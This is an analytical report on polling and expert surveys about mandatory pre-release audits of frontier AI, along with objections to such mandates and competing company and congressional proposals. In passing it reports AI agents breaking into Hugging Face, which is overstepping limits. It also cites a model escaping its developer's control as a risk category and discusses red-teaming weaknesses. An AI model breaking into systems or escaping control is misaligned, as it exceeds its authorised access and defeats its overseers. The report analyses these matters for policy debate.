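In January 2026, the polling firm Talbot Mills asked 2,010 Australian adults to choose among three approaches to AI regulation. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 53% chose a balanced approach with clear rules that still allow innovation, 36% chose strict rules that limit risk "even if it slows innovation", and 5% chose minimal rules that leave most things to the market. The balanced option let respondents avoid the trade-off between limiting risk and allowing innovation.

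The pollster then asked the people who had chosen balance which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Counting these leanings, 69% favored strict rules and 22% favored minimal rules. Among those who took a side, 76% favored strict rules.

Nearly half of that 69% (33 points) came from people who had first chosen the balanced approach. Most Australians lean toward strict rules, but only about a third chose them when they could have protection without giving up innovation. Polls with only two options can't identify the group that prefers balance. These people might support a short audit, which could look like a balanced policy, and oppose one that delayed a model for a year, but the survey had no questions about either kind of audit.

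People who used AI were more likely than others to choose balance (66%), and 32% of them ended up favoring minimal rules. So did 31% of adults under 30, compared with 11% of those 60 and older. American polls on required review show a similar age pattern.

The British and Australian results are easiest to compare with their wording alongside them:

| Poll | What people supported or chose | Drawback or benefit mentioned | For | Against, or for the alternative | Share of those taking a side |
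|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker, UK, September 2025 | No rollout until AI is proved safe | Slows things down | 89% | Not given | Not available |
| ControlAI, UK, January 2025 | Mandatory testing by a government institute | None | 82% | Not given | Not available |
| Parker, UK, September 2025 | Mandatory safety testing | None | 82% | Not given | Not available |
| Stone, UK, December 2025 | Government power to audit and halt risky AI | Voluntary safety avoids slowing innovation | 78% | 10% | 89% |
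| Internet Watch Foundation, UK, March 2026 | Testing for harms before release | None | 78% | Not given | Not available |
| Safe AI Campaign, Australia, January 2026 | Strict rather than minimal rules | Slower innovation | 69% | 22% | 76% |
| ITIF, UK, July 2024 | Moving responsibly rather than fast | Less speed; staying at the frontier | 43% | 39% | 52% |

### The European Union

Evidence from the European Union is thinner. In early 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 Americans. It found broad agreement in both Europe and the United States that AI needs careful management, but that statement is general enough that people who think companies should do the managing could also agree with it.

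Germany is the only EU member in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Germans preferred safety to innovation, governments to firms, and international to national rules, the combination the researchers consider closest to the EU's approach. Germans would probably support required testing in principle. But their views may be a poor guide to opinion in countries with less trust in government or more to gain from rapid growth.

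## What do AI experts think of required audits, and where do they differ from the public?

Specialists in AI safety and governance support audits before release at least as widely as the public does, and probably more strongly. But surveys have mostly asked them what companies should do, not what the law should require. Experts agree less about which laws to adopt and when. No published survey of AI experts appears to have asked whether they would still want an audit that delayed a release.

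### What safety specialists said in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed survey. In spring 2023, the researchers invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and 51 answered. About half of those who answered worked at "AGI labs", the researchers' term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks.

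Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the averages for the statements closest to audits:

| AGI labs should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them | 1.8 |
| Commission external red teams before deploying powerful models | 1.8 |
| Report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs | 1.7 |
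| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Reward people who report unknown flaws (bug bounties) | 1.5 |
| Commission third-party audits of their own governance | 1.3 |
| Treat significant updates much like new models | 1.1 |
| Register very large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Notify state bodies before deploying powerful models | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from rival labs examine models before deployment | 0.7 |

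Of 51 people, 50 (98%) agreed with audits, and the same number agreed with external red teams. Most agreed strongly. The average for audits was so high that, with one person disagreeing, at least 41 of the 51 (80%) must have chosen "strongly agree". By comparison, 53% of Americans strongly supported required independent review in Verasight's June 2026 survey.

Even if all 41 people who didn't answer opposed audits, 50 of the 92 invited (54%) would still be in favor. The wording of the statements is a bigger problem than the low response rate. They are about what companies should do, so someone could strongly agree and still oppose a law. They also don't mention any cost. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, and they didn't say when companies should start. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, so the ranking of the statements is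 more informative than the 98% agreement on audits.

The ranking suggests some reluctance to involve the government before a release. Respondents supported companies reporting accidents to state bodies, but gave only 0.9 to telling those bodies about a powerful model in advance, which is a far weaker duty than an audit. Lab employees gave it the lowest score (0.5), compared with 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 among academics, though the groups were so small that chance could explain the differences. Across all 50 statements, however, lab employees had the highest average, at 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and those differences were statistically significant.

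### When the question is about the law

Professional AI auditors were discussing legally required audits before ChatGPT existed. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organizations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. Their first recommendation was to legally require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. They also recommended formally evaluating auditors, and perhaps accrediting them. Auditors would gain work from such a law. Their field in 2022 was also mostly concerned with bias and other harms from narrower systems rather than frontier models.

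The clearest sign that AI researchers separate good practice from law comes from a survey on a different topic, AI that has experiences of its own, such as feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers on what should happen with such AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, the statement that developers should put safeguards in place now averaged 0.79. The statement that governments should pass regulation now averaged −0.09, so researchers were about evenly balanced on it. The gap between the two is far too large to be chance.

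The researchers clearly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate (−1.17). But they were no keener on waiting until such systems exist or are about to exist (−0.10) than on regulating earlier, so they seem to have been divided over timing. An audit requirement for frontier models would address dangers that are easier to demonstrate, and it might well get more support. Still, the result is a reason not to read the 98% as support for a law.

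*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most (87%) had worked for the US government. On the tradeoff between the speed of AI development and safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29% leaned toward speed or strongly prioritized it. The difference between the safety and speed groups is only about three people.

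The same specialists rated testing and evaluation as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The report puts the share who rated it highly at 74% in one place and 79% in another. Even at the lower figure, at least 42% (74 − 32) rated testing highly without leaning toward safety over speed, and these experts are the most likely to be concerned about how long an audit would take.

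A smaller group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, also answered questions about regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, announced in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that 93% of them favored "mandatory regulations". The underlying question was about the most effective approach to AI cyber risks, and the answers were more varied:

- 36% chose basic federal standards combined with rules for each sector.
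- 31% chose standards for each sector.
- 26% (about 11 people) chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

The first two options could include mandatory rules, so support for mandatory rules could be anywhere from 26% to 93%. The group agreed more on timing, with 85% wanting oversight in place before AI agents reach the cyber capabilities the survey described. Respondents all answered before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili expects such incidents would have changed the results.

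### Experts and the public on the same questions

The best comparison is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups (56% of experts and 58% of the public) were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

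Experts' greater optimism doesn't seem to make them want less regulation. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases can also think that companies should have to check it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. But the question wasn't about any particular rule, and people who agree that the government may do too little can disagree about whether to require audits.

MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* also put the same statements to 2,050 members of the public and 200 "tech experts". One statement was that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", and another was that industry should invest more in checking that AI is safe. Both groups supported regulation. But the statements mentioned no drawbacks, so the results can't show whether experts would give up a rule that had drawbacks more readily than the public would.

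On costs, I would compare only the American security specialists and the Australian public, whose surveys both offered balance as a middle option, and even that comparison is loose. The specialists were less likely than Australians to choose balance. Specialists who took a side were almost evenly split, while Australians' first answers favored strict rules over minimal ones by about seven to one. National security work may make people worry more about falling behind China. The wording also differed, and "speed" probably sounds better than leaving AI mostly to the market.

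### How the choice of experts shapes the result

An "AI expert" can be a person who builds models, studies their effects, audits them or advises a government on them. MITRE defined experts broadly, as people who worked in technology, followed technology news, attended conferences and belonged to professional associations, which would include many who have never tested an AI model. Pew looked for people who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favored those they already knew of. People who have built careers on AI risk are likely to think that companies should check for it.

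Experts' trust in companies also varies by employer. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A survey of mostly company researchers would therefore make experts seem much more trusting than a survey of mostly professors.

The 2023 ratings show how much the mix of experts surveyed can affect the result. Lab employees rated notifying the government before a release 0.5 on average, and academics rated it 1.5. If these averages are right, a survey with four lab employees for every academic would report 0.7, and one with four academics for every lab employee would report 1.3. Both would be accurate for the people they surveyed, but the first would suggest mild support and the second fairly strong support.

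Recruitment can have a similar effect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional networks and referrals, and they warn that the sample probably has too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The study also had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Even so, respondents were more divided about speed than the public usually is, so the funding doesn't seem to have produced an especially cautious group.

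In the seven-country experiment, well-educated professionals with high incomes cared less about safety than others, but knowing more facts about AI had little effect on this concern, so status is also a poor substitute for expertise.

### Why some people who like audits oppose a mandate

Competition between companies is one reason to make audits mandatory. A company might be willing to spend two months on an audit if its rivals did the same, but not if they could use the time to overtake it. Participants in a workshop Schuett and colleagues held during their survey named this pressure as an obstacle to safer practices. A law would remove the disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not their disadvantage against companies abroad.

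Other experts think audits are useful but not ready to be required by law. Their objections deserve serious attention, partly because many come from people who want audits to succeed.

#### Unclear standards

Without agreed criteria, two competent auditors could give Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, different tests and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is too dangerous to release. The 2023 workshop participants said that the field lacked good criteria for evaluating and auditing models. This was still a problem in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* said that most of what OpenAI's proposal for federal rules needed in order to work had yet to be built, including definitions of risk thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments.

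One reply is that a law can require audits and leave the details to a body that updates them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the US. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. I find this convincing for audits that check whether a company told the truth and followed its own policy, because the policy supplies a standard. I find it less convincing for audits that decide whether a model is safe enough, because there is no agreement on how safe is enough.

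#### Too few auditors

The number of auditors a country needs depends heavily on how often the law requires audits. Suppose ten large developers each release six major models or updates a year, and an audit takes one team two months, so each team can complete six a year. Auditing each developer annually would require two teams, while auditing before every release would require ten. If only five teams existed, either the shortage would delay releases, which no poll question has mentioned, or inexperienced auditors would fill the gap and audit quality would fall.

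Several security specialists in the 2026 survey said the government lacked the independent capacity to test AI systems. Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about public institutions more broadly. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

But waiting for enough auditors to appear may not work, because few people will train for a job that companies can decline to pay for. A law with a delayed start, like Illinois's, could create demand for auditors before audits are required. Auditors could also form consortia, so that a firm with cybersecurity experts wouldn't need its own biologists.

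#### Limited access

A legally required audit can still be inadequate. If Heron's developer lets the auditor send Heron questions but refuses to share training records or internal test results, the auditor may miss a problem the company already knows about. Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful about what they share, since a leak could give trade secrets to a rival or dangerous information to a terrorist.

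Financial auditors regularly handle confidential information, though, and some of their methods should carry over to AI audits. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. AI could also summarize material too sensitive to share. The access problem therefore seems more like a reason to write access rights into the law than a reason to have no law, since companies can refuse access without penalty under a voluntary system.

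#### False reassurance

Critics of red teaming worry that it can make an AI system look safe without showing that it is. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises had different goals, testers and methods, and no standard for reporting results. Companies published specific examples of harmful behavior in only three of the six cases. Some testers with limited time kept using attacks that easily made a model fail, which left harder and possibly more serious problems unexplored.

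Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning a display of security that reassures people without protecting them much, but they don't conclude that it is useless. They cite the 98% support for external red teams from 2023, describing the respondents as members of AGI labs, although only about half were. The two findings are reasonably consistent, since nearly all the specialists wanted red teaming, but the statement they agreed with didn't specify what the testers should look for, how long they should have or what should happen if they found a problem.

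Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that testers focus too much on the model itself. For example, Heron might refuse to reveal a customer's address in a test but reveal it after a company connects Heron to its email system. The three want red teams to question decisions at every stage, from whether to build a system at all to how to retire it. They also warn that red teaming is only for show unless the company tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes work.

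These criticisms apply most strongly to a law that only tells companies to red-team their models. A better law could require companies to state in advance which risks they are testing for, who the testers are and what counts as a failure. Feffer and colleagues provide a list of such questions. A third-party audit could then check the answers and whether the company fixed the problems the testers found. But an audit can also become theater if auditors only work through a checklist or depend on the goodwill of the company that pays them.

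#### Burdens on small firms

Large companies already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complicated approval process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that start-ups and open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models, would find it much harder. An audit law could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. The experts in Brandt and Segal's survey ranked a related risk, that AI companies would gain power over their regulators, among their top concerns.

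The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The lightest level of audit is estimated to cost up to $600,000, or about 0.12% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

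That largely answers the objection about cost, but a start-up could build a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, and still be exempt. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that start-up, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

#### Harm from delay

Delaying a useful model also harms people, even if they are hard to identify. If Heron could help hospitals find flaws in their software, a three-month audit would leave them exposed for three more months. But the same model may help criminals find those flaws. Among cybersecurity experts surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defense, while 57% expected it to favor attackers in the near term.

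How much delay is worthwhile depends on what the audit catches. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw. A light audit that delays each release by one month and catches 30% of them would stop 6 flawed models and add 100 months of delay in total, or about 17 months per flawed model stopped. A deep audit that takes six months and catches 90% would stop another 12 but add another 500 months of delay, or about 42 months per additional flawed model stopped. Someone could reasonably support the light audit and oppose the deep one, but someone who thinks a single flawed model could cause a pandemic would support both.

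Companies could reduce the harm by releasing a model in stages, with hospitals and other defenders getting it first while the audit continues. The specialists surveyed in 2023 rated staged release 1.3 on average. Staged release wouldn't help people who are waiting to use the model for something unrelated to security, and each early user adds some risk of theft or misuse. But it gives lawmakers an option between full release and no release.

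### What the companies want

The leading AI companies all say they accept some outside checks, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan under which the evaluator could not block a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. It also called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

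The heads of the three largest labs have compared their ideas for overseeing AI to different regulators. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models from the day it opens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Its reviews before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition for selling a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum, a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

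A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal.

Anthropic's reputation as the company most in favor of regulation suffered in October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report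 it within 72 hours.

The draft's limits on blocking a model drew the most criticism. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the government would have to prove such a risk in court, that evaluators would need no license, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

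Critics compared the leaked bill unfavorably to proposals by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an earlier draft from the two would have the government license independent auditors and require frontier developers to hire one for regular audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked bill much weaker than their FRONTIER Act. He argued that the leaked bill might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now.

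Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned the June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this reply inadequate, because lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. That criticism seems right to me. A company can sincerely support audits and still prefer a law that makes it hard for the government to act on a bad result.

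The public appears to want a lower threshold for blocking AI systems than the one in Anthropic's draft. In Verasight's survey, about 80% of Americans supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". A model likely to seriously injure 30 people would meet that description, but under Anthropic's draft, the government could not have blocked it unless it also threatened more than $1 billion in damage.
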